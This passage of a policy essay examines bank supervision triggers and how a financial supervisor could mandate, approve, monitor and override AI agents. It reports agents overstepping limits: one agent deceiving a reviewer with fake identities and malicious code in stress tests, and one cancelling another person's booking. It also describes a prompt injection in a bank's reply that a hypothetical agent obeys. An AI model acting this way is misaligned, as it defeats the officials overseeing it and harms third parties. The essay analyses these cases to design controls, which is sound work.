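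Yet the insurance fund lost 25.0% of failed institutions' assets in 2006–2010, compared with 20.6% in 1980–1994. This does not show that the triggers increased losses, because the later downturn was more sudden and the later figures include estimates of what the FDIC would recover over the next five to ten years.

GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) compares banks within the same crisis. Of the 569 banks that fell below the capital minimums between January 2006 and September 2010, 270 failed, and all of those failures cost the fund money. Only 30 of the 569 were open at the end of the period with adequate capital and off the regulators' list of problem banks. The median loss was 27.7% of assets for the 270 banks, compared with 29.1% for 25 banks that failed without first setting off a trigger. After GAO controlled for the banks' financial condition, losses at the 270 banks were 1 to 3 percentage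 points lower, but the difference was not statistically significant.

A group of 25 is too small to rule out a modest benefit. The comparison also misses any benefit from deterrence, because all the banks were subject to the same law. FDIC officials told GAO that banks often hold extra capital to avoid the triggers, which may have prevented some failures.

The main weakness is that reported capital falls late. When the FDIC obtained valuations for 190 failed banks, the median bank's assets were worth 36% less than its books showed. Such a bank could report capital of 5% and already be deeply insolvent. As a result, of 108 failed banks that had set off a trigger, 20 dropped straight from one of the top two categories to the lowest.

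Examiners usually saw trouble before a bank's capital fell below the minimum. In a review of 120 failures, they had given the bank one of the two worst CAMELS ratings a median of 275 days before it failed, compared with 107 days for the fall in capital. But GAO found many cases in which regulators took no enforcement action, or acted only in the last days before a bank failed or set off a trigger. Examiners said it was hard to restrain a bank that still looked profitable.

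Congress had anticipated part of this problem in a companion provision, which originally called for numerical standards on asset quality and earnings. Those standards could have forced action before capital fell. In 1994 Congress dropped that requirement and let regulators issue guidelines instead. Between January 2006 and March 2010, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency used the provision against 21 institutions, and the other regulators rarely used it. They said other orders were quicker and more flexible, but reviews of failed banks often concluded that earlier intervention would have been prudent.

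Silicon Valley Bank repeated the pattern in 2023, when it failed in a depositor run while its reported capital still put it in the top category. The scheme therefore imposed no duties on it, although its supervisors were free to act on other grounds. The Federal Reserve (2023) concluded in its own review that they had not fully appreciated the bank's vulnerabilities as it grew, and had done too little about those they identified. The case counts against relying on a capital trigger alone, but it does not support relying on discretion either.

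### How differently examiners rate the same bank

Discretion also makes treatment uneven. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) compared the ratings that state and federal examiners gave the same US banks as they took turns examining them. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did.

A later paper by Agarwal, Morais, Seru and Shue, *Weighted Noise*, examines CAMELS ratings from 1998 to 2020. It predicts the rating each bank should receive from observable data and compares this with the actual rating. The gap reflects the examiner's own leanings, statistical error and information that the data miss. Examiners rotate, which helps to separate these influences. Buch (2025), in *Comments on the paper by Sumit Agarwal, Bernardo Morais, Amit Seru*, reports the paper's main findings that judgement improves forecasts compared with a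 purely mechanical rating but also adds noise, often because some examiners are more conservative than others. Banks adjust their capital and lending in anticipation of this noise.

The paper recommends modestly limiting discretion rather than removing it, with algorithms providing an initial assessment. Buch, who chairs the ECB's Supervisory Board, sees the ECB's yearly review as similar. Software generates a risk score, officials may adjust it only within a set range, and a separate unit then compares the results across banks. She has an institutional interest in defending this method, but she also points out that the paper reports averages over calm and turbulent years. It therefore does not show whether judgement is most valuable when conditions change, which is also when a model trained on the past is least reliable.

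### From a public threshold to a learned model

A model that combines many indicators might trigger action sooner if capital reacts late and examiners hesitate. GAO tested a simple statistical model that combined capital with earnings, bad loans, holdings of securities and reliance on unstable funding. Using data from early 2008, GAO estimated that banks that later failed without setting off a capital trigger had an average risk of failure within a year of about 20%, compared with about 3% for healthy banks.

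A 20% risk of failure within a year is a useful warning but a weak basis for closing a bank. If the estimate is accurate, four out of five banks with that score will survive the year. A supervisor could reasonably send inspectors to all five, but closing them all would eliminate four banks that might have recovered. Waiting for a much higher score would bring back the delay that the model was meant to prevent.

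A capital threshold also has a legitimacy that a learned score lacks. Congress decided that banks with very little capital should normally close, even though some of them might recover, and voters can hold Congress responsible for that choice. A bank can calculate its own ratio, foresee the consequence and raise capital in time. If the regulator gets the ratio wrong, the bank can point to the error. A learned model's weights come from patterns in past data, the bank may be unable to calculate its own score, and retraining can change that score even when neither the bank nor the law has changed.

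Banks can manipulate the number that triggers action when they can foresee the rule. Of 314 FDIC-supervised banks that fell below the minimums, 69 had amended their financial reports, more often because examiners required larger reserves for bad loans than on the bank's own initiative. A secret model would be harder to manipulate, but banks would lose the chance to fix problems before the supervisor acts.

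A legislature could avoid some of these objections by enacting a formula that statisticians derived from past failures, with its weights published and frozen. This would again be a fixed rule, but it could become less accurate over time. In GAO's model, large holdings of securities lowered a bank's estimated risk of failure because the bank can sell them quickly to meet withdrawals, but losses on securities helped cause the failure of Silicon Valley Bank.

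The deadline is the part of Prompt Corrective Action that carries over best to AI. A supervisor could require an official to respond to a high risk score within 30 days, either by acting or, with a second official's consent, by recording why not. The score would determine when someone has to look at the bank, but people would still decide what happens to it. Automatic restrictions are harder to transfer. A stop on dividends is milder than closure and ends when capital recovers, but it still binds the bank. Under the US scheme, a regulator must offer a hearing before imposing one based on a judgement about the bank's condition.

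A model would bring only part of the gain in consistency. It would apply the same weights to every bank, which would remove the differences between lenient and strict examiners. But if it learned from their past ratings, it would also learn any leniency they shared. Its mistakes would then affect every similar bank at once, whereas the mistakes of individual examiners partly cancel out.

An AI model does not by itself protect officials from pressure the way a statutory trigger can. Regulators told GAO that the statutory triggers helped state authorities close failing banks despite significant pressure to forbear. Officials could point to a law they had no power to change. An authority that runs its own model can raise the alarm threshold or retrain the model when too many banks set off the alarm, and outsiders might never notice. The threshold would bind officials as the statute does only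 if it were public and they could not change it alone.

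## What an AI agent may do for a supervisor, and on what conditions

An AI agent can send a letter, change a record or close a finding itself, whereas a deadline attached to a risk score leaves every act to an official. The authority therefore has to decide in advance which acts the agent may take and when it must stop and ask. By law, an agent cannot take a reserved decision, but the authority writes its own rules for other acts. It can draw on a review of how the FCA might use agents, and on several texts that regulators and industry have written for financial firms.

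### The Mills Review

The FCA's Board asked Sheldon Mills to examine how advances in AI could transform retail financial services by 2030 and beyond. His report, *AI and the future of retail financial services* (2026), deals mostly with firms and their customers, but one of its seven priority recommendations concerns the FCA's own AI. Mills arranges uses of AI by the role left to the human, on a scale based on *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025).

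| Human role | What the AI does | Example in supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Serves as a tool for a defined task | Searching, summarising, drafting and checking |
| Collaborator | Plans and acts together with the person | The same |
| Consultant | Leads the work, recommends and asks for guidance | Linking evidence across firms and proposing further enquiries |
| Approver | Prepares or starts acts, while the person authorises key steps | Preparing information requests for an official to approve |
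| Observer | Acts continuously within set limits, while the person monitors | None, as the recommendation stops short of this level |

The labels describe the person, so at the Consultant level the AI consults the official and not the other way round.

Recommendation 6 is for the FCA to develop its AI to the Consultant and Approver levels, but not to Observer. Agents could sort firms' submissions, test evidence against the FCA's expectations, generate information requests and keep logs of open issues. Officials would remain responsible for key decisions, including whether to intervene or take enforcement action. Mills sees the main gain as detecting risks that no single firm can detect. If many lenders use the same model and an update changes its behaviour, each lender may notice only a weak signal, while the FCA could see the pattern across all of them.

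The model is a recommendation to the FCA, not FCA policy. Mills writes that the FCA "should consider" it, and leaves the decision to the FCA's Board and Executive.

The ceiling is also loosely defined. Mills describes the approver in one place as authorising the actions that the AI prepares, and in another as authorising only "key steps". If sending a routine request is not a key step, an agent at the Approver level could send it alone. The same recommendation would have the FCA automate routine, lower-risk processes, and it makes officials responsible for engagement with firms "outside agent-to-agent communication". An FCA agent that questioned a bank's agent several hundred times a day would come close to the Observer level, even if the FCA classed it differently. Mills leaves open whether the FCA should allow such exchanges widely or case by case.

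A single level of autonomy for a whole system therefore gives little guidance on how it may act. *Tips for Leaders on Delegating Security Work to AI Agents*, a guide for managers of IT security teams, separates authority (what an AI may do) from autonomy (how independently it may do it), and sets autonomy for each kind of act. The same agent might read reports on its own but need approval for every message it sends.

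### Designs written for firms

Mills wants the FCA's own use of AI to meet the standards the FCA expects of firms, but this is a policy aim. The main recent texts for firms do not bind supervisors and create few duties even for firms.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, consulted in 2026 on sound practices for financial institutions that adopt AI. It took comments until 22 July and planned to publish the final report in October. According to the law firm Orrick (2026), the draft was not meant as an international standard or a prescriptive approach, but the FSB strongly encouraged boards and senior managers to refer to it when considering strategy, technology and risk. A supervisor that followed this example would hold its own board responsible for the choice to use an agent, instead of treating it as an IT purchase.

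The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) goes into more detail in a framework for its examiners, issued on 4 November 2026 under the title *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for what its laws call artificial intelligence, and does not refer to machines that surpass people. The framework's central idea is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow, however simple or sophisticated the technology. For example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could present a greater risk than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts (OCC, 2026).

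Examiners may consider whether an act is reversible, how broad the system's permissions are and how sensitive its data are, according to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*. The OCC sorts uses into four illustrative tiers. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes Tier 4 as uses under human control that expose no customer or financial data, and Tier 1 as systems with significant autonomy that could affect customers or finances. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that the framework sets no new requirements and that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it.

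The OCC states in a footnote that it prepared the framework with the help of AI, and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it. The OCC presents this as part of its commitment to model best practice for the banks it supervises. This is a low-stakes use of AI, because examiners' guidance does not bind banks and the OCC can correct a bad paragraph in the next edition.

On 3 July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore, together with financial institutions and technology firms, published a white paper called *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR). It proposes a framework that industry developed under one of the authority's programmes, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026). Fintech News Singapore reports that the framework covers how an institution authorises an agent's act, triggers human review and records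 the decision, all before the act takes place. It is meant for agents that can initiate payments, submit trading orders or approve credit applications. The same order of steps suits a supervisor's agent because, although it moves no money, a letter it sends to a bank is as hard to take back as a payment.

### The parts of a mandate

A mandate sets out these ideas as a list that both officials and software can apply. Suppose a supervisor wants an agent to ask banks to explain odd figures in their quarterly reports. The numerical limits in this example are invented, and a real authority would set them based on its own workload.

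The mandate should name each act the agent may perform: read the reports, select one of twelve approved templates, fill in the bank's name and the figure in question, send the request, and file the reply. A general permission to "ask banks for information" is too broad, because it covers both a one-line query and a demand for five years of loan files. The agent may do nothing else unless the mandate expressly makes the act subject to approval. The IT security guide sorts acts into reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting, and this agent needs only the first three.

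**Data access.** The agent needs the bank's reports, the templates and earlier correspondence on the same point. It should not see whistleblower reports or open enforcement files, even though they might help it ask better questions. A question based on these could reveal to the bank that it is under investigation.

A bank's reply can contain text that a language model wrongly treats as an instruction, an attack known as prompt injection, and the bank has an interest in the outcome. The security guide recommends that an AI that reads untrusted content need approval for high-impact or hard-to-undo actions, or work under tighter safeguards. The simplest protection is to give the agent no power to close a query. It can file a reply and suggest that the answer is complete, but only an official can accept it.

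**Identity.** The agent should have its own account, separate from those of officials and other agents. If it uses an official's login, nobody can later tell which of them wrote to the bank, and the agent can see everything that official can. The bank also needs a way to check that a request is genuine, since fraudsters could imitate an authority that writes to banks automatically. Each request should therefore name the official responsible for the agent and carry a reference that the bank can verify on the supervisor's portal.

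The agent may have up to two open requests per bank and send up to twenty requests a day across all banks. Each request must give the bank at least ten working days to reply. These limits have to be enforced outside the model, because the model may fail to follow a limit written in its prompt. A mail gateway set to reject the twenty-first request of the day will do so even if the model misreads its instructions.

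SC Media's *The API was built for applications* describes a man in Melbourne who asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The gym's booking system did not check who was entitled to cancel a reservation, so the agent cancelled the place of the person ahead of him and could not undo it. The gym presumably never meant to let members cancel each other's bookings, but its software allowed it. The DFSA's *Frontier and agentic AI*, a research paper from Dubai's financial regulator that does not state the regulator's policy, says more generally that the effects of agents depend on their access and the controls around them as well as on the model's capability.

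The agent must get an official's approval before requesting data about named customers or proposing a shorter deadline, and whenever no template fits or the bank objects. The official needs to see the exact request and the evidence behind it. According to Steptoe, the OCC looks at whether the people overseeing banks' own high-consequence uses of AI have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene. An official who has the authority to intervene still can't do so in practice if eighty drafts arrive at five o'clock.

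Approval should also apply only to the text that the official saw. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* reports that some finance departments now bind a payment approval to the exact amount, recipient and account, so that an agent cannot alter the transaction afterwards. Approval of an information request would likewise be bound to its wording, the bank and the deadline. The agent would have to ask again after any change, even to a comma, which is tedious but much easier to enforce than a rule against "material" changes.

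The agent must not be able to supply the approval itself. Britain's AI Security Institute found 19 unauthorised actions in 122 test runs of agents built on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to SC Media. In the most serious one, an agent wrote malicious code and invented online identities to persuade a human reviewer to approve it. These were deliberate stress tests and caused no real harm, so they are weak evidence of how often a supervisor's agent would misbehave. But they are a good reason to accept approvals only from officials' authenticated accounts, in a system the agent cannot write to.

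**Logging.** As in SAFR, the system records the proposed act and the results of the checks before it sends anything. The log should contain the data the agent used, the versions of the model and the mandate, the text sent, and the name of any approver. The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* reports that the OCC's framework similarly points banks towards records that let them reconstruct significant AI actions. The agent may add entries but not edit them, and it sends nothing if the log is unavailable. Such a log can show what the agent did and what data it used, but not whether its stated reason was the real one.

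An agent's mandate should end on a fixed date unless the responsible official renews it. The security guide suggests that an agent whose permission has lapsed should act only with approval, so that work can continue. Permission should also lapse when the model changes. Steptoe notes that, according to the OCC, validating a system once may not be enough if its behaviour changes with updates, prompts or modifications by outside suppliers. A supervisor that buys its model therefore needs a contract that requires the vendor to give notice of updates, or it will not know when its tests are out of date.

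Even with conditions that stop the agent automatically, the authority has to be able to revoke or narrow the mandate at any time, because circumstances can change faster than permissions. During a bank run, for example, a routine question about the bank's reports could distract staff who are trying to find cash. Software could safely tighten the limits then, for instance by halting all routine requests to that bank. The responsible official should decide whether to loosen them, because an agent that can widen its own mandate has no effective limits.

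### Four banks in one morning

The quarterly reports arrive, and the agent finds something odd at four banks. At the first, bad loans have fallen by 40% while those at similar banks have risen. The agent fills in a request template that covers this case. The gateway confirms that the bank has only one other open request and that the deadline is long enough, the log records the proposal, and the request goes out. No official reads it before it is sent, but one will read a sample of such requests at the end of the week.

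The second bank has moved a large portfolio of property loans to a company outside the group. No template fits, so the agent drafts five questions and the gateway holds them for an official to review. She strikes out the fourth question, which asks for every loan contract since 2021, because the bank would need weeks to collect the contracts and a list of the fifty largest loans would be enough. She approves the new wording, and the gateway sends the questions exactly as approved.

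The third bank has ignored two requests. The supervisor could now compel it to answer, but that decision is reserved to people. The agent may gather the correspondence and draft a chronology. An official decides whether to use the power and what the bank must produce, and gives the bank the hearing the law requires.

The fourth bank answers at once and attaches a long policy document. The last page contains an instruction, in white text, for any AI reader to mark the matter as resolved. The agent fails to recognise the trick and recommends closing the query. Because the agent can only recommend, the query stays open until an official reads the reply and finds that it never explains the figure. If the supervisor had relied on the agent to recognise such text, the agent would have had to succeed every time. Withholding permission to close queries works even when the agent fails, provided that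 the official reads the bank's reply and not just the agent's summary.

The morning's work spans several of Mills's levels. The agent worked at the Observer level for the first bank and the Approver level for the second, and mostly assisted officials with the other two. The ceiling in Recommendation 6, taken strictly, would rule out the first request. That seems too cautious for a standard question with a generous deadline, if the authority has tested the template and can withdraw the request.

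### When approval is worth its cost

An authority could avoid these distinctions by requiring approval for everything, but approval takes staff time. In a letter to The Business Times, *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70–75% of the variable running costs of a customer-service agent in banking. Pan works for the database company MongoDB, and the figure covers one type of agent, so it can't be used to estimate a supervisor's costs. It does show that review can cost more than computing.

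For acts that the law allows an agent to take, a rough calculation can help to decide where approval is worthwhile. The following rule is an illustration and not a standard that any regulator has adopted. The authority requires approval if

p × L × (1 − r) × c > h

Here p is the chance that a proposed act is wrong, L is the harm in euros if it is, r is the share of that harm the authority can reverse, c is the chance that a reviewer catches the error, and h is the cost of the review. The left side is the average harm a review prevents.

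Suppose a standard request, if sent in error, would cost a bank €50,000 in needless work. The authority can withdraw the request before the bank has done most of that work, so r is 0.9 and only €5,000 of the harm is permanent. If 2% of requests are wrong, the average permanent harm is €100 per request, and a reviewer who catches half the errors prevents €50 of it. If the review takes an hour of an official's time, at €80 an hour, requiring approval costs more than the harm it prevents.

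Now suppose the agent sends a message about a bank's shortage of cash, and sending it to the wrong address would disclose the shortage to outsiders. The harm might be €20 million, of which a quick recall and a public statement could repair 30%. With the same error and catch rates, a review prevents €140,000 of harm on average. Approval would be worthwhile even if the official spent a week on it.

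The result changes when one error repeats. If the agent sends the same faulty template to 100 banks, the harm in the first example rises from €50,000 to €5 million, and a single review of the template prevents €5,000 of harm on average. Reviewing the 100 requests individually would cost €8,000 and mostly find the same mistake again. An authority should therefore have an official approve each template and each large batch, even where individual requests can go out without approval.

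The formula can mislead if the authority applies it mechanically. When officials approve without reading, c falls towards zero and the formula favours abolishing the review, although improving the review or withdrawing the agent's permission may be better. The value of 0.5 for c is only an assumption, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight. In the example of the cash shortage, a reviewer who catches half the errors still leaves an average harm of €140,000 per message. Unless officials would make similar mistakes themselves, the authority should not let the agent send such messages at all.

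The other inputs are uncertain too. An authority can reverse harm only after someone notices the error, so r is too high for mistakes that stay hidden. For a new agent, p is estimated from tests that may not resemble real cases. A cautious authority would start by requiring approval for every act, then drop the requirement for one type of request at a time, once officials can see from the log how often they had to correct the drafts.

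None of this allows an agent to make a decision that the law reserves for a person. Suppose an agent at the ECB proposes to refuse a candidate for the board of a small bank. The candidate would lose €20,000 in fees, half of which a later correction could restore. With the same error and catch rates, review would prevent only €100 of harm on average. If reading the candidate's file takes two hours at €80 an hour, review would cost €160, so it would not be worthwhile under the formula. But where EU data protection law bars a solely automated refusal, it does so whether or not review saves money. The formula also adds up gains and losses as if they fell on the same party, while here the ECB would save the time and the candidate would bear the loss from an error.

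Approval in the formula's sense would not satisfy the reservation either, because the reviewer only checks the agent's draft for mistakes. An official who takes a reserved decision may reach a different result even when the draft contains no mistake.

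## How officials approve and override, and how often it works

The approval formula assumed that a reviewer catches half of an agent's errors. The actual share depends on what the reviewer can see, how much time she has and what happens to her if she refuses approval.

### One approval, step by step

Suppose inspectors found that a bank was valuing its property loans with outdated appraisals. The bank has uploaded evidence that it has fixed the problem, and the supervisor's AI agent proposes to close the finding. Because the finding is serious, the mandate requires an official's approval.

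The agent submits the proposed closure with its reasons and the documents it used. The system keeps the finding open until an official approves the closure. If closures went through when nobody answered, forty findings could close during a week of staff illness. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that a checkpoint comes too late for consent if the agent has already changed a record or sent a message.

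The agent correctly reports that the bank has adopted a new appraisal policy, but the finding was about loans, so the official needs evidence she has chosen herself. She picks ten loans, opens their files and notes a provisional view before reading the agent's recommendation. Some radiology departments use the same order, according to TechDispatch's *Human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), a report by the technology unit of the European Data Protection Supervisor. The doctor reads the image before seeing the system's suggestion, which can reduce uncritical reliance on the system.

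An official who has five minutes to review a case can read the policy and confirm that it exists, but she doesn't have time to check ten loans, which takes an hour.

She also needs the experience to look beyond the policy. She gained it on inspections, but a colleague who has only reviewed agents' drafts may lack it. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, argues that people lose the skill to oversee a system once it takes over the work that gave them practice. It proposes that they regularly work without the system. The article offers no data on officials, but the risk is plausible for a task that people learn mainly by doing.

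Six of the ten loans still carry old appraisals, so she refuses. She must be able to do this without her manager's consent and without hurting her performance figures. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three groups. Advisers could formally override it, but TechDispatch reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above. A supervisor that rewards officials for the number of findings they close would create similar pressure.

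Finally, the official records her decision, the reason for it and the files she opened. A colleague can check her work from a note that six of ten loans still had old appraisals, but not from a ticked box. The system should also block the agent from resubmitting the same closure without new evidence, because repeated requests could eventually reach a tired official who approves it.

### Overriding an agent that has already started

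Suppose an agent is allowed to send standard requests without approval, and is sending one to 60 banks over three days. The template asks for figures from the wrong quarter. A bank calls to complain after 25 requests have gone out.

The official first needs a live list of what the agent has sent and what it will send next. Then she has to stop its letters at the mail gateway, which works whether or not the model follows instructions. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents evaluate the results of their actions and may retry or change their approach. If one letter is blocked, the agent might send the same question using another template, so she should withdraw its permission to send anything.

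The stop must also leave the work in an orderly state. If the agent logs each request as sent just before sending it, a stop between the two steps makes a bank appear to owe an answer to a letter it never received. The system should complete or cancel the step in progress and show the official which it did.

Any official on duty should have the authority to stop the agent, because a mistaken stop usually causes only some delay. Replacing the agent's work takes more knowledge, because the official must decide which quarter the banks should report on, cancel the 35 unsent requests and write to the 25 banks that have already received one.

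If the responsible official is absent, an act that needs approval does not happen, but one that proceeds unless overridden goes ahead. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control, which prevents failures before or during operation, from oversight, which mostly detects and repairs them afterwards. The power to override is control only if somebody notices the error in time. Here the bank noticed it before the authority did, so the override came too late to prevent anything for 25 banks.

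### What Article 14 requires, and of whom

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system in a safe state. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

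These requirements mostly concern the system's design. A system could meet them with clear screens and a stop button even if the officials using it miss most of its errors. The technical standard meant to make the article more concrete was still a working draft in early 2026, and Nannini and colleagues found that the EU's AI Office had not yet published guidance specifically on agents.

Article 14 probably does not cover most of a supervisor's own systems. It applies to high-risk systems, and Annex III of the AI Act lists the stand-alone uses that count as high-risk. INNOQ's *Annex III*, an unofficial summary, gives eight areas, none of which is financial supervision: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. According to the European Commission's *Essential Services* page, the entry on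 public services concerns whether a natural person qualifies for essential assistance, so it does not cover bank licences. Systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness are high-risk, but Recital 58 exempts systems provided for by EU law to detect financial fraud or for prudential purposes.

Some cases are less clear. A supervisor that investigates crimes might fall under law enforcement for that part of its work. A rejected director might argue that Heimdall, the ECB's tool for fit and proper assessments, evaluates candidates for a job, although the ECB only vets them. The Commission consulted on draft guidelines for classifying such systems until 23 June 2026, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*.

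The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days earlier and postponed them to 2 December 2027, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. The recitals of the law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), list late technical standards and late preparations by member states among the reasons. Supervisors therefore don't have to comply with Article 14 before December 2027, even for Annex III systems. Data protection law and the duties to hear the party and give reasons already apply.

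### What experiments show about reviewers

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight between June and August 2023. It asked 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany to choose whom to lend to or hire from 12 pairs of applicants. Of these professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 received advice from a "fair" model, and 477 received advice from a "generic" model that also used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans. Participants earned more if the applicants they chose had performed well in an earlier task.

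Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* that participants followed a generic, discriminatory model as readily as a fair one. Participants who decided without AI favoured women. This preference disappeared among those who used the fair model, while those who used the generic model discriminated against women. The fair model did not reduce bias by nationality.

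Yet participants followed neither model closely. Even when a model graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from a machine, rather than automation bias. The experiment supports the claim that human oversight does not reliably remove discrimination, but it is poor evidence that people accept whatever a machine proposes.

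Medical studies provide better evidence of that. TechDispatch describes one in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. Radiologists at every level of experience were significantly less accurate when the suggestions were wrong. In another, 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants for fictional patients were less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with an easily understood explanation.

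The setting may account for much of the difference. The professionals in the Commission's experiment used an unfamiliar tool for 12 choices and never learned whether it was right. They could also easily form their own view from a short list of attributes, which is harder to do with a mammogram. An official at a financial supervisor might begin as sceptical as the lenders but trust the agent much more after a year of mostly correct proposals. A trial in the agent's first month could therefore make officials' checks look more careful than they will be later.

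People may also follow advice selectively. In experiments in the Netherlands, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested whether people are more likely to follow advice that matches a stereotype. They found this pattern in a sample of the general public but not among civil servants, whom they tested soon after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm. They did not find that people trusted an algorithm more than a human expert. Gaudeul and colleagues also found that participants overrode the advice partly to suit their own preferences. An official who thinks a bank's managers are careless might approve a harsh proposal with little scrutiny but examine a lenient one closely.

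Overrides can also make decisions worse. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied US judges who overrode an algorithm's bail recommendations. Most of them did worse than the algorithm would have, but a small minority did better, apparently because they used relevant information that it lacked. A court can observe whether a released defendant returns for trial, but a financial supervisor seldom gets such a clear result, so it would struggle to tell which of its officials override well.

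In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, Gaudeul and colleagues heard that people put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and wanted better guidance on when to override. A supervisor could provide this guidance by listing typical errors, such as an agent treating a new policy as proof that practice has changed.

All these experiments predate current models. The Commission's team used random forests, a statistical method that combines many decision trees, and showed participants a grade for each attribute. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often a current agent is wrong. The findings about people are more likely to last, because checking still takes more effort than agreeing. They might understate the problem, since a current language model can give fluent reasons for a wrong proposal.

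Research on the supervision of agents is less direct. Shi and DiFranzo audited 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers. Forty documents made clear how the agent used its tools, but only 6 made clear where a person could intervene, and only 4 made clear whether an independent party checked the result. The audit covers what developers publish and includes no data on users, so it cannot show how often reviewers catch an agent's errors.

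### Six hundred proposals a day

Suppose an agent submits 600 proposals a day and officials spend 4 minutes on each. Review then takes 40 hours a day, which is a full eight-hour day for five people. If 2% of the proposals are wrong, there are 12 errors a day. If officials catch half of them, 6 get through each day, or 1,500 in a year of 250 working days.

Officials spend almost seven hours on review for each error they catch. An official who reads 100 proposals a day sees about two bad ones and may catch one of them.

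When the agent is more accurate, reviewers catch fewer errors for each hour they spend. If the error rate fell to 0.2%, the same official would see a bad proposal about once a week. TechDispatch notes that vigilance declines when errors are rare. If the catch rate then dropped from 50% to 20%, about one error a day would still pass, and catching each error would take 167 hours of review. Fewer errors would pass than before, but reviewers would contribute very little to the reduction.

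The table compares some remedies for the original 600 proposals and 12 errors. The catch rates are assumptions for illustration, not measurements.

| Method | Officials' time per day | Errors caught | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, 4 minutes each, catches 50% | 40 hours | 6 | 6 |
| Random sample of 10%, 20 minutes each, catches 90% | 20 hours | About 1 | About 11 |
| Two independent reviewers, 4 minutes each, each catches 50% | 80 hours | 9 | 3 |
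| AI monitor flags 70% of errors and 5% of correct proposals; officials take 15 minutes per flag and catch 90% | 9.5 hours | About 7.6 | About 4.4 |

Random sampling catches few errors but is a good way to measure them. After thoroughly examining 1,200 proposals over 20 working days, officials could estimate the agent's error rate to within about one percentage point. The unsampled proposals take effect without review, which is acceptable for a reminder but not for a message that could start a bank run. An authority can also sample more heavily where the stakes are high or the agent is uncertain. If half of all errors fell within the riskiest tenth of proposals, thorough review of that tenth would catch about 5 of the 12 errors. A quick look at every proposal would catch slightly more but take twice as long.

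The figures for a second reviewer hold only if the two people miss different errors. If both overlook the same subtle mistakes, adding the second reviewer helps less, and she may barely check the proposal once she sees that a colleague has approved it. The authority should therefore have both reviewers give their answers before either sees the other's. Since this doubles the review work, it suits a few serious proposals better than 600 routine ones.

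An AI monitor, a second model that checks the agent's proposals, has the best result in the table, but that result depends on the assumed 70%. A monitor built on the same model as the agent may miss the same errors, and hidden text in a bank's document could mislead both. Officials should also examine a random sample of unflagged proposals, because otherwise they won't learn what the monitor misses.

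A financial authority can measure how often its officials catch errors by planting test cases. Airport security uses software that inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately shows the screener whether she caught them. The authority could plant 12 flawed proposals a day among the 600, which would add 48 minutes of review. If officials caught 120 of the 240 planted in a month, the authority could estimate their catch rate for such errors at roughly 44% to 56%. Officials would also see twice as many bad proposals, which might keep them more alert. The gateway must recognise the planted cases and block them even if an official approves them. Planted cases can only imitate errors that the authority has thought of, so a high catch rate does not prove that officials would catch a new kind.

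### Can a weak check do harm?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. People often cannot do the checking that these rules require. The rules still make the system look safe, so an authority may adopt a flawed system it would otherwise have rejected. When something goes wrong, the authority can blame the official who approved it.

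Green would require an institution, before it deploys a system, to justify using the system at all and to provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The plan would then go through democratic review and approval. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also highlights this step.

One reply to Green is that a weak check still prevents some harm. In the example of 600 proposals, reviewers stop 6 errors a day. Whether this answers Green depends on what the authority would have done without the review. If it would have used the agent anyway, the review prevents those 6 errors. If it adopted the agent only because officials would check it, the errors that get past review should be compared with the errors officials made when they did the work themselves. If officials made 3 a day, the arrangement has doubled the number of errors.

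Article 14 of the AI Act directs human oversight in particular at risks that remain after a system has met the act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data quality, so a reviewer is not supposed to make up for a bad system. But the article applies only to high-risk systems, and most of a supervisor's tools probably fall outside that category.

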